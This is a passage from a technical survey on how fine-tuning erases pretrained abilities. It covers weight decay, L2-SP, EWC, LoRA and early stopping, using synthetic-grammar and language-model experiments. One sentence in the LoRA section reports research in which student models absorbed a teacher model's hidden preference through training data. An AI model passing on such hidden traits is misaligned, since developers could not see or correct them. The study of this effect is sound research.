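The values in the table are end points, and a fine-tune may stop long before it reaches them. Decoupled weight decay multiplies an unused weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the share that remains is

exp(−Σηλ)

where the sum runs over all the steps. With η = 10⁻⁵, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the sum is 0.001 and the weight loses 0.1 per cent. With η = 10⁻⁴ and 100,000 steps, the sum is 1 and the weight falls to 37 per cent of its pretrained value.

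Wang and Aitchison (2024) show in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that the weights AdamW produces are an exponential moving average of its past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. In fine-tuning, θ0 is the starting value of that average and still makes up a share exp(−Σηλ) of it at the end. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, with 1,000 steps per epoch, the timescale is 1,000 epochs, whereas most fine-tunes last between one and three.

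They also trained image networks and a small GPT model from scratch on datasets of different sizes. The best timescale, measured in epochs, stayed roughly constant, so the best λ fell as the dataset grew. The same would happen under a Gaussian prior of fixed width.

The learning-rate schedule and the definition of λ can both change this arithmetic. Learning rates usually fall during training, and a linear or cosine schedule that ends at zero roughly halves the sum. *Straight to Zero* (2025), which studies such schedules, shows that how much an update contributes to the final weights depends on more than the learning rate at that step. PyTorch and other major libraries multiply λ by the learning rate, as above, but the original AdamW paper does not multiply it by the base rate. In that version, λ = 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each step until the schedule lowered that fraction.

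### Weight decay in published recipes

The usual λ of 0.1 is a pretraining setting, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) calls the standard default. Fine-tuning recipes often set λ to zero. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses zero for one epoch on Tulu-3, a public instruction dataset. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) also uses zero, with 478 steps at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, as does *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), with 782 steps at 10⁻⁵. In these last two, a λ of 0.1 would have shrunk an unused weight by about 0.05 per cent or less.

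*Reasoning Core* (2026) uses weight decay, at λ = 0.01. For its larger models, the learning rate falls linearly from a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, so weight decay would take about 100,000 steps to shrink an unused weight by even one per cent.

Two published recipes show how much the predicted retention depends on the length of the run. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) follows a 2025 recipe from the company Thinking Machines Lab: 3,000 steps of full fine-tuning on worked solutions, with no weight decay. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the settings for an open model with seven billion parameters. One version ("Think") learned from long reasoning traces and another ("Instruct") from shorter instruction data. These settings do not include weight decay, so the last column below shows what λ = 0.1 would do.

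| Run | Peak learning rate | Steps | Shrinkage of an unused weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* | 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, Instruct | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 to 6,800 | 0.8% to 1.7% |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, Think | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 47,600 to 95,200 | 11% to 21% |

The step counts for Olmo Hybrid are the total tokens divided by the batch size of about one million tokens. The lower count applies if the total already includes both epochs. The first row accounts for that recipe's linear decay of the learning rate to zero. The Olmo Hybrid rows assume a constant learning rate, and decaying it to zero would roughly halve their shrinkage.

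Weight decay has no effect in the first recipe because it is switched off. Even the usual pretraining value would shrink the pretrained weights by only 1.5 per cent. Shrinking them by ten per cent in 3,000 steps at that value would require a peak learning rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and the model would probably break first. When the experimenters trained a small Qwen model at a rate of 10⁻³ without weight decay, its accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, dropped from 27.0 to 0.3 per cent.

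Setting weight decay to 0.1 could matter in the Think run, but that run covers nearly three million examples, far more than a narrow fine-tune. The same setting would have much less effect in reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the post-training of Olmo 3, an earlier model in the same family. Its reinforcement learning stage had 450 steps of four minibatches each, at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Over those 1,800 updates, λ = 0.1 would remove about 0.02 per cent of an unused weight.

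Rounding can cancel even these small effects. Neighbouring values in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, differ by at least about 0.4 per cent, so a weight shrunk by one part in a million rounds back to its original value unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

### Early stopping as a penalty

In the lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Ghodsi calls early stopping probably the most common form of regularisation in the field. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* describes early stopping as an implicit bias toward the initial solution. We can calculate the strength of that bias in the quadratic model.

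Gradient descent with small steps closes the distance to the target exponentially. After T steps at rate η, a direction that started at θ0 has reached

θ = t + (θ0 − t) exp(−hηT)

so it keeps a share exp(−hηT) of its original distance from the target. Under L2-SP, with training run to the end, the share is λ/(h + λ). If we set λ = 1/(ηT), this becomes 1/(1 + hηT), and the two can be compared directly:

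| hηT | Kept by early stopping | Kept by L2-SP with λ = 1/(ηT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

They nearly agree where the new data pull weakly. Where the pull is strong, early stopping gives up more.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping with an L2 penalty for linear regression that starts from zero. No choice of λ makes the two methods identical in every direction, but λ = 1/(ηT) brings them close. They proved that early stopping's expected error in estimating the true coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of the L2 penalty. With the best setting for each method, early stopping's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the L2 penalty. These bounds concern how well the model learns the new task and don't directly measure retention.

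Early stopping and an explicit penalty can also replace each other. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that early stopping does not help once the explicit penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, stopping at the right time gives an error close to that of the best penalty.

The formula also shows how large λ must be for L2-SP to matter. In the run with η = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, early stopping acts like a penalty of strength 1/(ηT) = 100. An L2-SP penalty with λ = 0.1 is a thousand times weaker, and over the whole run it would undo at most about 0.1 per cent of a weight's displacement. Someone who replaces weight decay with L2-SP and keeps the same λ can therefore expect almost no change in a short fine-tune.

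### Weight decay under LoRA

Under LoRA, weight decay shrinks only the factors A and B, and when their product BA is zero, the model's weights equal the pretrained weights θ0. Weight decay therefore pulls the weights toward θ0 in LoRA, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls them toward zero.

In the simplest case, where A and B are single numbers a and b and the fixed scale s is 1, the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). For a given change c = ba, the penalty is smallest when a and b both have magnitude √|c|, where it equals λ|c|. This minimum penalty is proportional to the size of the change, whereas the L2-SP penalty is proportional to its square.

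For matrices, the singular value decomposition splits BA into at most r independent directions with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Sharing each σ equally between the two factors gives a total cost of

λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

The sum in brackets is the nuclear norm of BA, and no other way of splitting BA into two factors gives a smaller sum. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) sets out this equivalence for LoRA, and *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) traces it to a 2010 result on low-rank matrices.

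A nuclear-norm penalty cancels small changes completely. In the quadratic model, if the new data favour a change of size c, the result is a change of c − λ/h, or no change if λ/h is larger than c. With λ = 0.1, the strongly contested direction moves by 0.9 and keeps 0.10 of its old value, close to the 0.09 under L2-SP. The weakly contested direction does not move, so it keeps all of its old value, compared with 0.91 under L2-SP. Weight decay under LoRA should therefore concentrate the change in a few directions and leave the rest unchanged.

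Some experiments support this. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare with LoRA and found that more weight decay lowered the ratio of the nuclear norm to the ordinary (root-sum-of-squares) norm of BA, a sign that the change was concentrated in fewer directions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on data from a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as a liking for cats. Students with rank-8 adapters picked up the preference more readily than those with rank-256 adapters, but with a tuned L2 penalty on the factors, the rank-256 students matched or exceeded the rank-8 students. A penalty on the factors can thus have a similar effect to a lower rank, and here it helped the model absorb a preference that its developers might not want.

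The equivalence may not hold in a short run. *GPart* (2026) notes that the penalty on the factors is only an upper bound on the size of BA. The penalty matches the nuclear norm only when A and B are balanced, and LoRA starts them unbalanced, with B at zero and A nonzero. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that training with an L2 penalty closes the gap exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on λ. Under gradient descent with small steps, the imbalance between the factors shrinks as exp(−2ηλT) over T steps. At η = 10⁻³ and λ = 0.1, the timescale is 5,000 steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs.

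Weight decay acts faster under LoRA than in full fine-tuning, for two reasons. First, *LoRA-Muon* (2026) notes that decaying both factors multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, so the product shrinks about twice as fast as normal. Both it and *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) correct this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ) instead. The second reason is that LoRA uses higher learning rates (η). *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four commercial tasks. The best LoRA rate was about 10⁻³ throughout, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

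Their runs used 5,000 examples, or 625 steps at their smallest batch size of eight. With λ = 0.1 and a cosine schedule that ends at zero, an early contribution to the fine-tuning update BA would shrink by only about six per cent by the end. In full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, an unused weight would shrink by about 0.09 per cent over the same number of steps.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

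The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further from θ0. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model fine-tuned with a penalty for moving away from θ0 behaves almost as if its outputs were linear in the weights. A stronger penalty makes the approximation more accurate but can reduce performance on the new task. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* compared small transformers with linearised copies. The copies matched how fast the real models adapted to the simplest patterns, those between neighbouring tokens, but did not match their adaptation to the more complex patterns that followed.

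Another assumption, which may not hold, is that the new data define a finite target. The loss on a training example keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the right token, even when it already predicts that token correctly. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites the standard result for logistic regression: if a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the weights settle into a fixed direction but never stop growing. The weights of a language model that has memorised its fine-tuning data could keep changing in a similar way, and more epochs would then cause more forgetting with little new learning.

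Early stopping resembles L2-SP less closely under Adam than under gradient descent. Under gradient descent, a direction with h = 0.01 starts moving a hundred times more slowly than one with h = 1, so stopping early protects it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so weights with these two values of h initially move at about the same speed if their gradients are steady. Stopping early still limits how far all the weights move, but it gives much less extra protection to those with small h. Random variation between batches can also move weights in directions where the average gradient is zero.

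In a network with more than one layer, early stopping can also favour different solutions from an L2 penalty toward the starting point. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies a simple network in which each input has its own coefficient, built by multiplying weights together. In this network, the main bias from pretraining depends on which coefficients are non-zero and on their signs. Their sizes add only a smaller correction, whereas an L2 penalty would depend on them directly. The main bias also does not remove coefficients that pretraining wrongly made non-zero.

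Finally, an ability rarely depends on a single direction. If a signal passes through ten weights in a row, and fine-tuning shrinks each from 1 to 0.91, only 39 per cent of the signal gets through. Normalisation between layers might restore its strength, and the same small changes elsewhere in the network might do no harm. The share of each weight that survives is therefore a poor guide to how much of an ability survives, unless we know how the network combines the weights.

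## Experiments on small models whose knowledge is fully known

Nobody can list everything a published language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell exactly what a fine-tune has removed. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial data whose rules they wrote themselves. They then know what the model learned and which parts the fine-tuning data leave out. They can also rerun the whole experiment with one setting changed, which makes it much easier to establish causes.

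### A thin change on top of an intact ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with about three million parameters on strings of letters from a formal grammar. Each string came with an instruction, such as to count how often "a" occurs in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b". In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

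If "b" had been rare in pretraining, fine-tuning on these strings quickly ruined the model's accuracy at counting "a". When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, however, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at counting "b". Jain and colleagues chose the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task, but deleting so few could hardly have created a counting ability from nothing. A linear probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the model's activations. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a "wrapper", a small local change on top of an ability that stays largely intact.

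They also retrained the fine-tuned models to count "a". If "b" had been common in pretraining, accuracy recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. If "b" had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had originally learned to count "b". The difference is modest, although the control also needed a higher learning rate.

In a more realistic test, they trained models to write short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining, these models put twists in 44 to 88 per cent of their stories, compared with 31 per cent for a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. However, some of the models still often wrote twists after fine-tuning, and one put them in 69 per cent of its stories before any retraining. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples.

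The conclusion also depends on the learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, probe accuracy fell if "b" had been rare in pretraining. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in transformers they compiled from a hand-written counting program. A large enough rate changed which letter the attention layers picked out if counting "a" gave no shortcut to the new answer. The counting models trained for only 10,000 steps, so longer fine-tuning might have done more damage.

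### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee, Saxe and Sclocchi measured how long a suppressed ability lasts. Their data come from an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and rules repeatedly replace every symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols until only tokens remain.

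Suppose S can become PQ, P can become ab or cd, and Q can become bd or ca. S can then produce abbd, abca, cdbd or cdca. The pairs ab and cd are synonyms, since both express P. If we delete the rules that turn P into cd and Q into ca, the only sequence left is abbd, and a model fine-tuned on it should stop writing cd. But it might still recognise cd as a form of P, and so predict that a form of Q comes next.

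The main experiment uses 24 symbols at each level, six rules per symbol and four levels of rules. These rules can generate about 11 trillion sequences, each 16 tokens long. Every pair of symbols belongs to only one parent symbol, so each sequence has exactly one correct analysis. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps, using 128 new sequences at each step. For fine-tuning, they kept three of the six rules for every symbol, which left about 344 million possible sequences. They added no new rules and used no replay, and the baseline runs had no weight decay.

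The generation probe is one of several measures of forgetting. It parses sequences the model generates, using the full grammar, and calculates the share of rule uses at each level that involve a deleted rule. This share starts at one half.

The representation probe takes a sequence made with kept rules and replaces one pair with a deleted synonym, for example changing abbd to cdbd. The swap does not affect what should come next, so a model that knows the grammar should have nearly the same internal state after either version. The similarity between the two states starts close to 1. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also replaced the underlying symbol with a different one, to measure how similar the states are when the inputs differ in meaning.

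The researchers trained the linear probe to identify a symbol from the model's activations, using only sequences made with kept rules. They then tested it on deleted rules, where guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The probe succeeds only if the model encodes deleted and kept rules in the same way. A failure might mean that the model has lost the deleted rule or now encodes it differently, so they also measured how well the model predicted a last token made with kept rules when the earlier text used deleted ones.

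During fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the output fell from one half to almost zero at every level. The lowest level changed first and the root last, with a timescale at level ℓ proportional to

(number of rules kept)^(ℓ/2)

When fine-tuning kept three rules, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. In pretraining, the factor was about six. Luo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is quicker because it can reuse structure the model has already learned. They derive the fine-tuning timescale from the size of the first gradient step, which is smaller for higher levels because deleting those rules changes the next-token probabilities less. The derivation strictly covers only the lowest level, and they leave open why it also agrees with the results for the others.

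The internal representations lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. Long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules in its own writing, it could still use their appearance in earlier text to predict the next token almost as well as possible. This ability declined when the representations began to degrade, and all three probed levels began to change at similar times.

The same thing happened when they gave the model the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and let it write the rest. After suppression, it usually wrote a correct second half using kept rules, even if the first half contained deleted ones. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote second halves that did not fit the first. It almost never made these errors when the first half contained no deleted rules.

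### Why the representations fade later

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise. Even when the average gradient no longer affects a deleted rule, random differences between batches still move the weights that represent it.

Their test relies on Adam's rescaling of gradients, which makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate η. If the steps for a weight all go the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary randomly, the distance is only about η√t. Reaching a distance d therefore takes

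d/η steps under a steady gradient, and (d/η)² steps under noise.

For a distance of 0.01, the three learning rates in their experiment would give:

| Learning rate | Steps under a steady gradient | Steps under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 | 1,100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 | 110,000 |

The results fit this pattern. Curves from different learning rates lined up when Luo and colleagues multiplied the number of steps by η for output suppression and by η² for both internal probes. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew roughly as √t, as it would in a random walk.

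A lower learning rate should therefore reduce the drift even if training runs long enough to change the outputs by the same amount. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, ηt stays the same, but the noise moves the weights only about a third as far.

Another possible cause of the decline is that the ordinary loss keeps making the deleted rules less likely after they have almost disappeared from the output. Luo and colleagues tested this with "bounded suppression", which changes the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score is more than 8 below the highest. A gap of 8 makes a token about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations declined along the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

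Earlier theory also predicts slow movement after the training loss reaches its minimum. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) studies stochastic gradient descent near a connected set of weight settings that all minimise the loss. Noise from the random batches keeps the weights moving along this set. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to Adam. With learning rate η, Adam takes around 1/η steps to reach the set and then moves along it over around 1/η² steps.

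In these theories the noise also systematically pushes the weights toward flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The η² result alone is consistent with both this effect and a pure random walk. Growth as √t suggests that most of the movement is random, but a smaller systematic part could still cause much of the damage.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) finds that batch noise alone can make representations drift, and that they drift more slowly for inputs that appear often. If the same is true of transformers, abilities that are never needed for the fine-tuning data would be the least protected from drift.

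### What the penalties change

In the quadratic model, unpenalised fine-tuning did not change the weights in unused directions. Noise does move the weights in those directions, and L2-SP then pulls them back towards their pretrained values.

We can estimate its effect by treating each update to an unused weight as a random step of size η. If x is the weight's displacement from its pretrained value, then

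x ← (1 − ηλ)x ± η

Without the penalty, x keeps growing as η√t, but the penalty limits the typical displacement to about √(η/2λ). For η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.022, which noise would take about 50,000 steps to reach without the penalty. At η = 10⁻⁵, reaching the corresponding limit would take 500,000 steps, so here too the usual λ would hardly matter in a short run.

In the grammar experiment, L2-SP stopped the weights from drifting further, and a larger λ kept them closer to θ0. With a strong enough penalty, the linear probe's accuracy on deleted rules stayed near 100 per cent throughout the run. The weakest penalty only delayed the drop in accuracy.

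Weight decay had the opposite effect. When its timescale, 1/(ηλ) steps, was shorter than the time noise took to degrade the representations, the linear probe failed after about 1/(ηλ) steps. When it was longer, noise caused most of the degradation, and weight decay made the probe fail only slightly sooner.

Neither penalty changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output. The rules were suppressed long before either penalty could take effect, and suppressing them required only a small movement away from θ0, which the fine-tuning gradient then maintained. Even the strongest L2-SP penalty left only slightly more deleted rules in the output. L2-SP would therefore suit a developer who may want to restore an ability later, but it would not keep the model using that ability.

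### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45 per cent of the output at each level. This experiment used only one random seed.

After suppression but before representational loss, retraining restored the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them, with the largest advantage at the root. By the end of fine-tuning, only the root could still be relearned faster than from scratch. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new model learns it quickly and retraining first had to undo the suppression.

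Relearning also became slower while the linear probe still worked almost perfectly. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely during this time, so retraining had more to undo. Slow relearning can therefore indicate either deep suppression or real loss.

### Fine-tuning on new rules and facts

Replacing rules contradicts what the model learned, whereas deleting them does not. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the model soon performed about as well as if it could use only the levels below the change. Replacing the rules at the lowest level left it close to random guessing. The model then slowly relearned the structure, including higher levels whose rules had not changed. Their probe used the new grammar, so it does not show whether the old representations survived.

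In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer invented biographies of 4,000 people in two groups, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace, half of the possible answers were used for group A and the other half for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and afterwards declined slowly.

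Their explanation begins with what the facts have in common. In a simplified model, each fact has a key

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one, and α sets how much they share. Any two keys overlap by about α. Training on n new facts therefore shifts the internal state of every old fact by α times the average error signal, while each new fact's own error reaches its state with a weight of only 1/n. With α = 0.5 and n = 128, as in their simulations, the common part has 64 times the weight.

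Early in training, all the new facts push the model towards group B's half of the answers. This shifts every old fact the same way, making group A's answers less likely. The network also rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift starts to interfere with them, and training partly reverses it.

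Palit and colleagues confirmed this in the transformer by subtracting the common change from the model's output scores, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the simplified model, the decline occurs because each old fact moves toward the answers of the new facts that its key most resembles, so slow forgetting need not come from random noise like that in the grammar experiment.

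Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Recall of older facts recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. They caution that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

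Removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the older facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. An L2-SP penalty might do little to prevent such a shift, since the new data push the weights strongly in that direction. LoRA would still allow the shift, because an update of any rank can contain a single direction.

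### From grammars to natural text

The grammar is easy to analyse partly because its rules are so separate. Deleting one leaves the others correct, whereas facts and skills in natural language often share words and features. The runs also lasted up to ten million fine-tuning steps, ten times as many as in pretraining. If only the learning rate mattered, 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ would cause as much noise-driven drift as ten steps at the main experiment's rate of 10⁻⁴, so an ordinary fine-tune would suppress behaviour but hardly affect the representations.

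Luo and colleagues' own experiment on natural text casts doubt on this. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, using machine translation to supply the missing versions, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its representations of French began to degrade after about step 100. Its internal states for real French sentences became more like those for the same sentences with the words shuffled, and a relevant French context stopped improving its predictions.

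A model taken from step 100 relearned French almost immediately. Models taken from step 1,000 or later took nearly as long to relearn it as a model that had learned only English took to learn it. The stages came in the same order as with the grammar, but the model reached the second one within the length of an ordinary fine-tune.

Weight decay can't explain this, because at their settings it would act over about 170,000 steps, and runs without it gave similar results. Noise may not explain it either, because they report only one fine-tuning learning rate for this model and so didn't test the η² pattern. Fine-tuning on English might keep changing features that the model also uses for French. They saw the same sequence when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, though each of these experiments used only one fine-tuning seed.

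The largest models Luo and colleagues tried were the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model. They rewrote about 835,000 Python files to use a single style of indentation or of string formatting, and fine-tuned the models for 30,000 steps. They report a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting only "in limited cases". Because indentation is a surface habit, even a clear result would have been weak evidence about whether a large model keeps its factual knowledge or its ability to reason.

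## Experiments on language models: penalties on the weights

In the grammar experiments, L2-SP preserved the model's representations of the deleted rules, while weight decay made the model lose them faster. Researchers cannot check each rule separately in a language model trained on natural text, so their experiments measure broader effects, such as how much worse the model predicts general text or how many more test questions it gets wrong.

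### EWC, L2-SP and LoRA on the same task

*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* compares several methods, each at several strengths, on OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 128 steps on 65,536 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained only the first weight matrix in each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They used AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for full fine-tuning.

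They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 1,024 tokens of MiniPile, a mixed corpus similar to OPT's pretraining data, and learning as the fall in loss on unseen text from WikiText-103. Both are in nats, the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms. Unpenalised fine-tuning raised the loss on MiniPile by 0.268 nats, which means that the probability of the right next token fell by about 24 per cent on (geometric) average. These are the averages over three random seeds:

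| Method | Setting | Forgetting (nats) | Learning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | | 0.268 | 0.588 |
| EWC | λ = 4 × 10³ | 0.209 | 0.596 |
| EWC | λ = 4 × 10⁴ | 0.094 | 0.614 |
| EWC | λ = 4 × 10⁵ | 0.018 | 0.624 |
| EWC | λ = 4 × 10⁶ | −0.011 | 0.567 |
| L2-SP | λ = 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.633 |
| L2-SP | λ = 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.625 |
| L2-SP | λ = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.569 |
| L2-SP | λ = 1 | −0.021 | 0.473 |
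| LoRA, rank 8 | rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.136 | 0.555 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.256 | 0.632 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.284 | 0.663 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | rate 10⁻³ | 0.533 | 0.593 |
| Per-unit projection | C = 128 | 0.024 | 0.621 |
| Per-unit projection | C = 256 | 0.011 | 0.619 |

Negative forgetting means that the model ended up slightly better at predicting MiniPile than before.

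The last two rows show the paper's own method. Each hidden unit in these blocks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. In OPT-1.3b, the output is zero for 96 per cent of all pairs of a token and a unit. Changing a unit's weights has no effect on such a token unless the change switches the unit on. The method therefore protects each unit only on old tokens for which it is active. It picks up to C of these tokens, writes the unit's inputs on them as the rows of a matrix A, and after each step replaces the total change u in the unit's weights with

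u − Aᵀ(AAᵀ + ρI)⁻¹Au

where ρ is very small. The corrected change has almost no effect on the unit's sum for the chosen tokens. In Bayesian terms, this resembles a prior with almost no variance along the rows of A and no restriction in other directions.

With C = 128, the method restricted on average about 34 of the 2,049 directions in which a unit's weights can move, and removed 91 per cent of the forgetting. Blocking 259 random directions removed only 14 per cent. The choice of tokens also mattered. With C = 64 and the same number of restricted directions per unit, forgetting was 0.025 nats when the method used each unit's most active tokens, 0.056 with random tokens and 0.091 with the tokens on which the unit was furthest from switching on. A random selection of a unit's active tokens worked about as well as the most active ones.

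LoRA caused between 5.7 and 22 times as much forgetting as the method did with C = 128. L2-SP with λ = 0.3 caused as much forgetting as the method did with C = 256, but the model learned 0.049 nats less. EWC with λ = 4 × 10⁵ did not differ significantly from the method at either setting, in forgetting or in learning. The researchers expected EWC to do well because a weight's Fisher information also depends only on tokens that activate its unit.

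Whether EWC beats L2-SP depends on how much forgetting is acceptable. L2-SP at λ = 0.1 forgot less and learned more than EWC at λ = 4 × 10⁴. But reducing L2-SP's forgetting to about 0.01 nats also removed much of its learning. EWC at λ = 4 × 10⁵ forgot 0.007 nats more than L2-SP at λ = 0.3 but learned 0.055 nats more. The exact level of forgetting at which EWC overtakes L2-SP is uncertain, because the paper used three seeds and tested each penalty against the paper's own method, not against the other penalty.

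The quadratic model suggests an explanation. A mild L2-SP penalty limits changes to the many weights over which the old text and the new task conflict only weakly. EWC lets those with low Fisher information move, and their small movements may add up to noticeable damage. A strong L2-SP penalty also blocks changes that the new task needs, while a strong EWC penalty still allows them in weights that matter little for the old text.

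This comparison favours EWC in one respect, because the researchers estimated its Fisher information from 2,048 tokens of MiniPile and measured forgetting on other text from MiniPile. The result supports the prediction that EWC protects what its chosen data cover, but it does not show how EWC affects abilities that those data miss. The researchers also compared the zero-shot accuracy of models trained with unpenalised fine-tuning and with projection methods on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks. Unpenalised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, and per-unit projection with C = 128 lowered it by 1.0.

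### Why such a small L2 penalty worked

L2-SP at λ = 0.1 cut forgetting by 79 per cent in only 128 steps. The earlier calculation for gradient descent predicts almost no effect, because early stopping with this experiment's learning-rate schedule should already act like a penalty of strength 156, which is far larger than 0.1.

AdamW probably explains the difference, because it rescales the gradient of a penalty in the loss together with the gradient from the new data. The penalty's effect then depends on the relative size of the two gradients, even when both are tiny. The penalty's gradient is λ times the distance a weight has moved. As a rough illustration, suppose the gradient from the new data has a total length of 1, spread evenly over the roughly 400 million weights in this experiment, so that each weight's gradient is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A weight that moved in one direction throughout the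 run would travel about 0.006. At that distance, a penalty with λ = 0.1 has a gradient of 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the penalty would outweigh the new data long before the weight got that far.

A decoupled version of L2-SP would instead reduce each weight's distance from its pretrained value by a fraction ηλ at each step, as AdamW's weight decay shrinks weights toward zero. At these settings it would have almost no effect. Replacing decoupled weight decay with an L2-SP penalty in the loss, while keeping λ at 0.1, may therefore make a large difference in a short fine-tune.

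### Moving the weights back after training

EWC and L2-SP both increased learning at some penalty strengths. The unpenalised run learned 0.588 nats, and L2-SP at λ = 0.01 learned 0.633. A penalty can improve results on unseen text if ordinary training moves the weights too far or fits the noise in small batches.

Another result in the paper points the same way. WiSE-FT is a method that leaves training alone and afterwards moves the weights part of the way back toward their pretrained values:

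θ = θ0 + α(θ_fine-tuned − θ0), with α between 0 and 1

Applying it to the unpenalised run left no measurable forgetting on MiniPile, and the model still learned 0.590 nats, as much as the full run.

At equal forgetting, the paper's own method, per-unit projection with C = 64 or 128, learned only 0.006 to 0.008 nats more than WiSE-FT applied to the unpenalised run, and three seeds were too few to rule out chance. The researchers chose α using the same texts on which they reported results, which slightly inflates WiSE-FT's performance. Combining projection with WiSE-FT did better than WiSE-FT alone, and with C = 128 the model learned 0.626 nats at zero forgetting.

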